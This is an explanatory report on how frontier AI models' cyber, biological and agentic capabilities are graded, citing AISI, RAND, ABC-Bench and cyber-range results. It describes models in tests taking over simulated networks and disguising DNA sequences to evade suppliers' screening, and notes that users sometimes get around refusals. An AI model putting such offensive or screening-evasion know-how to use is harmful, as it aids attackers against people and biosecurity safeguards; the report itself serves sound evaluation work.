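Some of the "cyber-strengths" on Irregular's list have little to do with technical skill. They include access to Microsoft's internal documentation for Windows, which would make developing attacks much quicker, and the ability to insert a hidden weakness into a widely used technical standard. A brilliant hacker working alone would struggle to get either.

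*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND on protecting AI models from theft, sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind them. OC1 covers amateur attempts. OC2 covers opportunistic attacks by professionals, comparable to what one capable person could do with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 covers attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders, comparable to what ten experienced professionals could do with several months and up to $1 million.

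The top two tiers cover operations by the world's most capable institutions, which are mostly state bodies. An OC4 operation is a standard one for these institutions, with about 100 people working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. An OC5 operation is a top priority, with about 1,000 people working for several years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Because RAND grades the operation rather than the attacker, the same intelligence agency can mount either kind.

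Compared with these tiers, UK AISI's scale has a gap between lone experts and states. A lone expert without inside access would rank no higher than about OC2, however experienced, so UK AISI's levels 1 to 4 all fit into RAND's bottom two tiers. UK AISI's next level is a state, which leaves no level for a criminal gang of ten, although such gangs carry out many of the most damaging ransomware attacks.

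RAND's tiers describe what an attacker brings to an operation, not how difficult each step is, so they can't replace the levels. They are more useful for asking which of a state's advantages a model could supply, the most obvious being labour. If a model can do an expert's work cheaply, a well-funded attacker could run 100 copies of it and have something like the staff of an OC4 operation. The copies might all make the same mistakes, which 100 people with different backgrounds would not. The attacker would also still lack a state's legal protection, its control over communications networks and any access it had built up over the years.

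UK AISI has not published tests at either state level (5 or 6). In 2024 it had no tasks at those levels, only two at level 4 and few at level 3. US AISI and UK AISI say that automated tests for the state levels are inherently difficult to prepare because state actors are so sophisticated and use so many resources. The 2026 version of the suite also stops at level 4, the expert level. A model that solved every task in it would have reached at least level 4, but its score would not show whether it had reached level 5.

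### Results from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, models still struggled with cybersecurity challenges written for students. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) describes tests of five publicly available models on 83 challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 that the institute had commissioned privately. With three attempts at each, the best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university challenges, they sometimes worked out how a file operated but made no progress on any other type of problem. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so they had probably not just memorised published solutions.

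By the end of that year, the upgraded Claude could solve 90 percent of the non-expert tasks on the 0 to 6 scale within ten attempts, and o1 could solve 79 percent. At apprentice level, o1's score is 46 percent in the summary of the o1 report but 36 percent in the detailed results. The higher figure is probably right, because there were 13 tasks and six successes would be 46 percent, while no whole number of successes would be 36 percent. Somebody may have mistakenly copied the 36 percent from o1's apprentice-level score for finding vulnerabilities alone, which the report also gives as 36 percent.

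Even the correct figure is very uncertain. By the institutes' formula, six successes out of 13 have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Which model did better also depended on the test. Claude beat o1 on UK AISI's non-expert tasks, but o1 beat Claude on Cybench, by 45 percent to 35. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, which the testers only partly fixed, and this may explain part of the difference.

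The best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 percent in late 2023 to 50 percent by 2025. Progress in 2025 was larger than the increase from o1's 46 percent in 2024 suggests, because the scoring method became stricter. In 2024 a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, while the 2025 score is an average over all attempts. On Cybench, o1 scored 45 percent by the first method and 35 percent by the second.

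The biggest change came at expert level. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete these tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. UK AISI gave it up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) for each attempt at the harder tasks, 20 times the limit for the easier ones. Some of the success therefore came from letting it work for longer.

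OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports success rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 leads Mythos Preview by less than three points, and Mythos Preview's score is more than four points lower here than in UK AISI's earlier post, so these results do not establish which of the two is better. Both models lead the others by more than 16 points, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

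The expert-level tasks that these models still fail are apparently not the longest ones. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, covers six tasks that would each take a human expert more than eight hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once the institute removed a 2.5-million-token limit. Yet GPT-5.5 failed nearly three in ten attempts at expert-level tasks. Some of those failures must have come on shorter tasks, which suggests that even a short task can be hard for a model because of the skill it requires.

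An expert-level score may not show whether a model could carry out a real attack. UK AISI stresses that even its expert-level puzzles test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across several machines. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, was blunter in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), saying that current tests measure only the most basic capabilities and are very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater's company sells more realistic testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but his point is close to UK AISI's.

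Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also reach high scores soon after closed models do. In its July 2026 post, UK AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models released four months earlier. It had not matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and the institute does not claim to know how long that will take. Once an open-weight model does match them, its developer will be unable to withdraw it or control who uses it.

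## How biological and chemical ability is graded

UK AISI grades a cybersecurity task by the years of experience a person would need to complete it. Biology and chemistry have no such scale, partly because a year of laboratory work in one area is not equivalent to a year in another. Someone who has spent ten years working with yeast could be close to a beginner with viruses. An assessor would therefore learn very little about what a model can do from a "ten-year level" rating in biology.

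Scoring is also harder. Software can check the answer to a capture-the-flag task at once, whereas a biological procedure may have many workable versions and take weeks to test. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that cybersecurity experts can also compare their estimates with breach reports and databases of known flaws. Sophisticated biological attacks, however, are so rare in modern times that nobody can work out from past cases how often a person of a given skill succeeds at a given step.

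Assessors instead compare models with trained scientists, and they test separately how well models answer questions, write laboratory protocols, work out why an experiment failed, and design things with software tools. Models don't acquire these abilities in that order. In AISI's tests, models outscored experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, some months before any model wrote a feasible protocol.

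### Answering questions

AISI's two private question sets cover experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. Human experts averaged 48 percent on the chemistry set and 38 percent on the biology set. In 2022, models scored roughly 23 percent in biology, about 40 percent below the expert baseline. They first beat that baseline at the start of 2024 and were well ahead by 2025. In chemistry they were further behind but catching up quickly.

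These relative scores are easy to misread, because the baseline limits how far above it a model can score. A perfect score would be 163 percent above the biology baseline but only 108 percent above the chemistry one. A model 60 percent above both baselines would have scored 61 percent in biology and 77 percent in chemistry.

AISI's figures cover models released up to October 2025. More recent scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the AI company Reflection's first model, Beam, with 12 other open models. One of its tests, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, has 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

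Beam scored 48.5 percent and came eighth of the 13 models. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 59.3 percent and the worst scored 43.2 percent. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports that 33 percent is above the median for expert biologists, so all of them beat the typical expert.

Reflection ran these tests itself. Companies normally want high scores, but a middling score in this field supports Reflection's conclusion that Beam adds little risk beyond that of comparable open models. Reflection also counts refusals as wrong answers on this test, so some of the models may know more than their scores indicate.

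### Writing protocols

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Human experts need several hours to write one for the kind of task AISI uses, while a model needs seconds. *Long-Form Tasks*, a December 2024 post by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, explains how AISI marks the results.

Domain experts write a list of requirements for each mark from 0 to 10 (AISI's later results use a scale from 1 to 10). To earn a mark, a protocol must also meet the requirements for every lower mark. A language model grades the protocol by working up the list and stopping at the first requirement that the protocol fails. It grades each protocol ten times, and the median is the score. A protocol that scores 5 or above counts as feasible.

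This method can give very different protocols the same score. One might score 2 because it omits a single essential component near the bottom of the list, even if the rest is excellent, while another scores 2 because almost everything in it is wrong. The difference matters for judging danger, because a knowledgeable user could repair the first protocol but not the second. To distinguish such protocols, AISI also awards partial credit for each requirement a protocol meets, wherever it comes in the list.

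In one of the published tasks, which was harmless, models had to plan how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants. The automatic grader rated 86 percent of the protocols from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61 percent of those from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human experts then checked a small sample of the protocols it had rated feasible and marked down more than 70 percent of them. In many cases, the automatic grader had accepted a generic component where the marking scheme required a specific one.

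Some protocols that lost marks may still have scored 5 or higher, and the marking scheme may have been too strict, as Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge. But the disagreement is too large to treat the 86 percent as the share of protocols that would have worked.

AISI has since had selected model-written protocols carried out in a laboratory, and reports that they proved feasible. This is much better evidence than a grader's opinion, but because the protocols were selected, the results don't show how often models' protocols succeed. According to AISI's marking scheme, models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

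A human baseline would have helped in judging how difficult these tasks were, but AISI had none in 2024. Grading feasibility still has an advantage over any comparison with experts, because a threat actor needs a protocol that works, whether or not a biologist would have written a better one. The weak point is the threshold of 5, which AISI set on the advice of only a few experts.

### Troubleshooting in text and from images

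Even a good protocol can fail in the laboratory, and someone then has to find the cause. Pencharz and colleagues suspect that this troubleshooting is a major bottleneck, and a written plan does not test the ability to do it.

Human experts averaged 44 percent on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions and 38 percent on its chemistry ones. By 2025 the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts in biology, which works out to about 83 percent. Language models graded these answers too. AISI says checking the quality of such graders remains a significant focus of its work.

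The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, is harder and more specialised. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model scored 43.8 percent on its questions about laboratory problems, while virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas of expertise. Anterola and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, at about 52 percent.

Their list also puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at only about 41 percent, lower than the leading model's score four months earlier. The figures probably come from different versions of the test or different ways of running it. They support the claim that models score well above virologists on this test, but a gap of a few points between two models means little.

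LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from 2024, tests troubleshooting in another way. Experts take a working protocol and introduce an error that would clearly make it fail, then describe the failure and ask the model for the cause. The original questions were multiple choice. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, describe a harder version in which the model has to find the error itself, sometimes in a long published document.

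The model is also allowed to name only one error, because models tend to suggest several possible changes. This rule makes the test more realistic for novices. An experienced scientist given ten suggestions can often see which is most likely, while a novice might have to try them all.

Novices may also struggle to describe what they see. AISI therefore tests models with photographs and questions like those a beginner might ask, for example about contamination or an instrument reading. Human experts scored 42, 48 and 64 percent on the three tasks. Until recently, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could, but in mid-2025 they outscored the experts for the first time.

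These results weaken one argument for the lasting importance of tacit knowledge, which is that a beginner cannot put the problem into words. But the tests still begin with a useful photograph, and a beginner who doesn't notice that anything is wrong will not take one.

### Agent tasks in biological design

A model can also do part of the work itself, using databases and design software. Although models struggled to finish AISI's plasmid designs, the institute thinks their help might still cut such work from weeks to days for a trained person.

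Laurent and colleagues also found that models did much worse when they had to fetch a sequence from a database than when they received it with the task. The models' average scores hid large differences between skills, with models better at assessing a whole sequence than at picking out or altering an exact part of it. Access to software tools raised the scores considerably.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison with human experts. It has three tasks. In Fragment Design, the model designs pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together. In Screening Evasion, it disguises a sequence so that suppliers' safety checks would miss it. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes the program for a robot that joins DNA. Software marks the answers and gives partial credit.

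The human experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task.

| Task | Mean expert score | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
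| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 (four models) |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Every model with a usable score beat the median expert on every task, but on Fragment Design a mostly wrong answer could have been enough to do so. The published means and percentiles imply that seven of the 12 experts scored almost nothing on that task, while four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks, so the median expert scored close to zero.

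Liu and colleagues suggest this is because they set the tasks as programming problems, while a biologist would normally design DNA fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool. Some experts made programming errors, and some might have done better with feedback after an early task. The results show that models are very good at this kind of work when it is done in code, but not that they understand DNA design better than most molecular biologists do. The best comparison is probably with the five experts who succeeded. Four of the eight models scored above 0.9, better than four of those five experts.

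Refusals complicate the scores further. Three models refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, and a fourth refused more than 90 percent. Liu and colleagues leave refused attempts out of the average, so a model that refused half the time and answered perfectly otherwise would score 1.00, rather than the 0.50 it would get if refusals counted as wrong answers. Leaving them out is the better way to measure ability, since users sometimes get around refusals, but it leaves fewer attempts to average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at least half of its attempts at Fragment Design, so its perfect score there comes only from the rest.

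Models did worst on Screening Evasion, even when the refusals are excluded. Liu and colleagues explain that the other two tasks draw on published methods, while Screening Evasion requires the model to work out something new. That would make it partly a test of reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still scored 0.78, higher than any of the 13 human experts.

Scores in a simulation can also be too low. When Liu and colleagues ran a model's programs on a real robot, all three attempts succeeded, a better rate than in the simulated test. A human assistant had passed error messages back to the model until each program ran, whereas in the simulation the model did not always check its own work. A user who understood neither the biology nor the code could have passed on those messages.

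### From K1 to K6

None of these tests covers everything an attacker would have to do. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, K1 to K6, and ask which tests are relevant to each. They usually treat K1 to K5 as the full chain and K6, avoiding detection, as an addition.

| Stage | What it involves | Main barrier | How far models have come |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1, ideation | Choosing an agent, reading the literature and planning | Information | Close to the maximum on written questions about biological threats |
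| K2, acquisition | Obtaining the agent or the materials to make it | Physical access and suppliers' checks | Unclear; OpenAI has relevant agent tests but has not published its methods |
| K3, enhancement | Making the agent more dangerous | Tacit knowledge | About 52 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 22 percent for virologists |
| K4, formulation | Making the agent stable and usable as a weapon | Tacit knowledge | Little evidence; one of OpenAI's troubleshooting tests covers part of it |
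| K5, delivery | Spreading the agent to its targets | Physical and operational | No specific test |
| K6, evasion | Avoiding DNA screening, disease surveillance and identification | Institutional | No test in Anterola and colleagues' list, though ABC-Bench covers DNA screening |

The numbers give the order of the steps, not capability levels, so grading capability would require a separate scale for each step. A model that helps with K5 isn't two grades better than one that helps with K3, and it might know much less biology.

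Assessors have plenty of evidence for K1 and parts of K3, where they can use written questions, but little for the physical stages. K4 and K5 have no generally accepted tests, although Anterola and colleagues consider them the stages with the most serious potential consequences. A model's biology grade may therefore look much more complete than it is. For example, if a developer reports "expert level" based on five tests that all concern K1 and K3, the grade does not cover delivery.

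The evidence for K3 is also weaker than it appears in the table. Anterola and colleagues define the stage as making an agent more dangerous, but the Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory problems. Someone could explain very well why a virus culture failed without knowing how to make the virus more dangerous. A test reported by Anthropic, on designing biological sequences with a particular function, is closer to the definition. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model scored above the 75th percentile of human participants. Anthropic described this result as an early sign that is necessary but not sufficient for designing something new and dangerous.

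The list of stages may be part of the problem. Anterola and colleagues adapted it from a five-stage list by OpenAI and replaced the third stage, "magnification" (producing more of the agent), with "enhancement". But an attacker who uses a known agent would still have to produce it, without having to enhance it. The troubleshooting tests would fit much better under production, and a complete list probably needs both stages.

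Their paper has no equivalent list for chemistry, since the only types of misuse it covers are biological and cyber. Some of the stages, such as acquisition and delivery, would also apply to chemistry, but chemical agents don't reproduce, so an attacker has to make or obtain the full quantity. AISI's chemistry questions test knowledge relevant to several stages of a chemical attack, so a single score can't show which stages a model could help with.

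The physical barriers can also change. Anterola and colleagues expect design software to affect K3 most, and laboratory automation to affect K2 and K4. They also mention systems that connect AI agents to robots and smart glasses, so that a model can watch an experiment and advise the person doing it. None of the projects they review demonstrates a complete attack, but an assessor who leaves K4 and K5 untested because they are "physical" could miss the point at which the physical barriers no longer hold.

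### What "above expert level" means

A model rated "above expert" has outscored the experts, but it may still be unreliable. If experts score 38 percent on a test, a model can score well above them and still get more than a third of the answers wrong. The experts' low scores don't show that they were incompetent, because AISI made its questions difficult on purpose. A test on which experts scored 95 percent would leave almost no room to measure anything better.

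All-or-nothing marking lowers scores further and can make a modest advantage look large. Suppose every question has six statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly 78 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the virologist gets all six right on about 22 percent of questions (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22). A model that judges each statement correctly 87 percent of the time does so on about 43 percent. The model's score is almost twice the virologist's, although it is only nine percentage points more accurate on each statement. Both scores are close to those Chan and colleagues report for the Virology Capabilities Test.

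All-or-nothing marking can be reasonable, because a person who follows five correct pieces of advice and one wrong one may well end up with a failed experiment. But under this marking, scoring twice as high as experts does not mean having twice their knowledge.

The experts in AISI's "doctoral baseline" were a less uniform group than the term suggests, because AISI treated four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent to a PhD. Someone with that background may know a great deal about dangerous pathogens but have little laboratory experience.

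Even in a group made up entirely of laboratory scientists, most would probably have to answer some questions outside their speciality, because few biologists know every subject in a broad test of more than 280 questions. A model can beat their average by being fairly good at every subject, without being better than a specialist at any of them. The Virology Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test give stronger evidence that models can beat specialists, because the experts answered questions matched to their own fields and models still outscored them.

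Which comparison matters more depends on the threat actor. Breadth helps a lone actor without specialist colleagues, but a trained virologist would need a model that knows more virology than they do. Assessors should report separate scores for breadth and depth to show who is likely to benefit.

A median score also doesn't show how well the best experts do. One expert got full marks on ABC-Bench's Fragment Design, so no model can beat that score. A well-funded group could recruit someone that skilled and would then gain little from a model that only beats the median, except perhaps speed.

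The written questions about biological threats that Anterola and colleagues assign to K1 are also saturated. They no longer distinguish between the best models, which could still differ greatly on harder tasks.

Harder tests can restore the difference, but they also change what a score means. Laurent and colleagues developed LABBench2 because models had come close to the maximum score, or beaten humans, on parts of the original LAB-Bench. Accuracy was between 26 and 46 percent lower on the new version, depending on the model and the kind of task. The models were no less capable, but they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and often had to find the relevant document first.

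OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a test of 750 tasks, written by experts and modelled on requests that a working scientist might make. Each task has an average of about 25 marking criteria, which let assessors see which parts a model gets wrong, so the test should stay informative for longer than one with a single right answer per question. Assessors still need a human baseline, and finding enough scientists to complete long tasks in their own fields will be expensive. Human experts spent 175 hours on ABC-Bench, which has only three tasks.

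## Agency and reasoning as separate scales

Two models can have about the same knowledge and still differ greatly in what they get done. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models available by July 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 83.3 and 82.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 84.4 and 87.1 percent on WMDP's biology questions. But on GAIA, a set of tasks that require a model to search the web, read files and use other tools, DeepSeek-V3 scored 20 percent and Claude scored 60 percent.

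Part of the gap may exist because the testing software suited one model better. Longer reasoning explains little of it, because Claude still scored 56 percent with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. Claude was probably much better at carrying a task through.

### What agency is

Agency means carrying out multi-step tasks with tools and little human help. In a multi-step task, the right next move depends on what has already happened, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Tools let a model change something outside the conversation, such as a file or another computer. "Little human help" means that the model detects when a step has failed and tries something else without being told. An assessor gives the model an objective and records how far it gets, so agency in this sense doesn't imply that the model has wishes of its own.

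A task can be hard without requiring much agency. Shanghai AI Laboratory's other test of agency uses problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest. DeepSeek-V3 scored 35.8 percent on these problems, and Claude scored 28.7 percent. Each problem includes all the information the model needs, and the solution is a single program. Such problems test reasoning and coding far more than the ability to keep a long task on course, so DeepSeek-V3's lead is consistent with its poor result on GAIA.

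### Four combinations of knowledge and agency

Knowledge and agency can each be high or low, and each combination leaves a different part of the work to the user.

The models that struggled with AISI's plasmid designs in 2025 had a lot of knowledge but little agency. A user would have had to check and complete the design, which takes training.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is strong in both reasoning and agency, at least in cybersecurity. It solves most expert-level puzzles, and it can take over a simulated company network by itself once the user gives it an objective and a way into the network.

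Low knowledge with high agency is the hardest combination to find, because developers train general models on so much text that few lack knowledge of any subject. In one milder case, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored well below Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro (65.6 percent against 73.8) but almost three times as high on GAIA (34.6 percent against 12.1). A developer could create a more extreme case by removing virology from the training data of a model that is good at using software. AISI reports early evidence that removing harmful data can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving benign ones. Such a model could still run design software for a virologist who told it what to make. If it could search the web, it might also find some of the missing knowledge, so removing the data would offer limited protection.

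Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored low on both agency and reasoning. It came last on MMLU-Pro (48 percent) and GAIA (4.9 percent), and it solved none of Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks. Its knowledge was low compared with other models, but it still scored 71.6 percent on WMDP's biology questions, while two human experts averaged 60.5.

### Measuring agency by the length of a task

The best-known measure of agency is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and AISI adopted it for cybersecurity.

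Assessors begin by estimating how long each task takes a human expert. UK AISI timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The model then attempts every task, usually several times, and the assessors fit a curve to its successes and failures. METR uses a logistic curve, which has the form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and k determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and k that best match the observed results. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half for any value of k, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

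If a model has a 50 percent horizon of one hour and k is 1, the curve gives it an 80 percent chance of success on a 15-minute task, 67 percent on a half-hour task, 33 percent on a two-hour task and 20 percent on a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore 15 minutes. If k were 2, the 80 percent horizon would be half an hour, with the 50 percent horizon still at one hour. A horizon is therefore of little use unless the assessor also reports the success rate it refers to.

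The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a human would take, though people tend to read it as the model's time. The model may finish the task in minutes or work on it all day. It also fails half of hour-long tasks, so it isn't dependable on them.

According to AISI, the 50 percent horizon for cyber tasks rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026 the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, using an 80 percent success rate and only models released since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The change raises the implied yearly growth in the horizon from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

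The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. METR uses different tasks, so the agreement makes it less likely that the trend is specific to AISI's test set. But both series rely on the same method and many of the same developers' models.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. UK AISI cannot say exactly how wide, because the two models almost never failed even its longest tasks, and the longest takes an expert only 12 hours. An assessor cannot fit the curve without failures. If a model succeeds at everything, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200.

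UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. The limit makes models comparable, but it also means the horizon partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens. An attacker who can pay for more tokens should expect to get further.

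### Counting linked steps

Most of these tasks are self-contained puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute began to build its own simulated networks because capture-the-flag tasks are unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. In AISI's cyber ranges, computers, services and weaknesses form a chain, so the model has to complete one step to reach the next. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

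The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A completed attempt counts as 32 steps, so Mythos Preview's seven failures must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of its lead therefore came from the three attempts it completed.

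GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts in the first results, reported by Digital Watch, and in three of ten in UK AISI's May post. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of Cooling Tower, so its failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial machinery.

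Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one chance at each, it would have to succeed at each step 96.3 percent of the time to finish 30 percent of its attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). To finish 60 percent, it would need 98.4 percent. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can often retry them, but the same effect helps explain why a modest improvement to one model might double its completed attacks.

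Tests of separate steps can mislead. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory built a test that chained three known vulnerabilities across two connected networks. Three models broke into the first machine, but none reached the final objective. Some failed to use what they had learned from the first break-in, and some lost track of their goal. Adding harmless machines to a network also hurt performance, even when the model could exploit the vulnerable machine on its own. The laboratory concluded that success against an isolated target is a poor guide to performance in a more realistic setting.

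The Last Ones is also unrealistic because nobody defends the network and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. But models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so the completion rates probably understate what they could do with more tokens.

Step counts work only if the assessor knows the route in advance. Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), had no planned route, so the institute could report only whether each run succeeded, how long it took and what it cost. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 11. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

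GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. The "five hours" in Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a range its own specialists had spent five months building, so it seriously misjudged how fast agency was improving.

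### Measuring how much help a model needs

Assessors can also grade agency by how often a person has to intervene. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) combines this with task length in its four risk levels for "advanced autonomy":

| Risk level | What the model can do | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour | Not specified |
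| Medium | More complex tasks, equivalent to a few hours of human work | Needed for complex errors or changes in the operating environment |
| High | General tasks equivalent to several days of work, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level | Not needed for complex errors in the general tasks |
| Critical | The whole of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour | None |

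The scale works well as long as task length and independence rise together. But a model that can work for days and needs human help twice a day fits neither Medium nor High. Microsoft also doesn't specify a success rate, so two assessors could disagree about whether a model that finishes half of its multi-day tasks "can" do them.

A more controlled method is to set the same task with different amounts of help. AISI did this with plasmids. In the easier version, assessors told the model which database entries to fetch. In the harder one, they told it to fetch the pieces of a virus, but not which pieces or how to find them. The difference between the two scores gives some idea of how much work a user would have to do beforehand.

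More help doesn't always lead to better results. Shanghai AI Laboratory gave its models either brief or detailed guidance on exploiting a vulnerability. Detailed guidance usually improved their performance, but some models succeeded with the brief version after failing with the detailed one. The laboratory suggests that following a human solution may have kept them from finding their own.

Assessors should also record what each intervention supplied, because a count alone doesn't distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of agency. If a model resumes progress once somebody supplies a missing fact, it lacked knowledge. If it already had a correct plan and still couldn't carry it out, as happened with Claude on a network task in 2024, the problem was more likely agency.

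### Reasoning and recall

A model that remembers an answer has looked it up rather than reasoned it out. A beginner may have to calculate at length to solve a chess position that a grandmaster can solve from memory. Likewise, a laboratory problem can test one model's reasoning and another model's memory, depending on what each learned in training.

One way to separate reasoning from recall is to test a model with its thinking mode on and off. Both modes use the same trained model, so stored knowledge cannot explain a difference in the scores. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* contains such results for three models. The first figure in each cell is the percentage score without thinking, and the second is the score with it.

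| Model | WMDP biology | Predicting whether a protein is toxic | Troubleshooting protocols (LAB-Bench) | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3 → 87.1 | 72.5 → 86.7 | 63.0 → 73.2 | 56.4 → 60.0 |
| Qwen-3-32b | 82.9 → 83.4 | 80.4 → 86.4 | 46.3 → 63.0 | 33.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen-3-8b | 77.0 → 78.6 | 47.1 → 84.7 | 29.6 → 52.8 | 12.7 → 13.3 |

Thinking hardly affected the WMDP scores, as one would expect if those questions mostly test recall. It raised the troubleshooting scores by 10 to 23 points and the toxicity scores by 6 to 38. On GAIA, one model improved a little, one stayed about the same and one got worse, which suggests that longer reasoning does not by itself provide agency.

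The comparison is imperfect because models still reason somewhat with reasoning mode off, thinking can help a model remember, and the laboratory capped the length of answers given with the mode off. Still, the comparison is the clearest evidence in the report that domain knowledge, agency and reasoning can vary separately.

### Tests meant to require reasoning

AISI uses long-form tasks, such as writing a laboratory protocol, to test how well models use knowledge in complex reasoning. The model has to choose a method, put the steps in order and anticipate problems. A model that has memorized a similar published protocol could skip much of this, so these tasks test reasoning best when they combine requirements not found together in any published protocol.

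Faults an assessor introduces are harder to look up. BioLP-Bench has 800 test cases based on real laboratory protocols, in which the model has to find the change that would ruin the experiment and ignore harmless ones. Human experts found 38.4 percent of the errors, while OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1 percent. But a model that remembered the original protocol could find the fault by comparing the two versions. Thinking mode raised scores on this test by only two to four points, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 44.6 percent without it. The test may therefore involve less step-by-step reasoning than it seems to.

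The most convincing tests use problems that nobody has solved before. Screening Evasion, in which models had to disguise a DNA sequence, and Zero Energy both used such problems. AISI switched off internet access during the Zero Energy runs, and the models could not have memorised a route because nobody had planned one. According to Help Net Security, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, combine what they learned from different systems, and build or repair their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour.

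The models also needed detailed knowledge of operating systems and cryptography, and enough agency to keep working for many hours. GPT-5.6 Sol could have failed because it lacked sufficient knowledge, agency or reasoning. Zero Energy is good evidence that the Astra models can reason about unfamiliar problems, but it can't be used to grade reasoning separately.

### SciKnowEval's five levels

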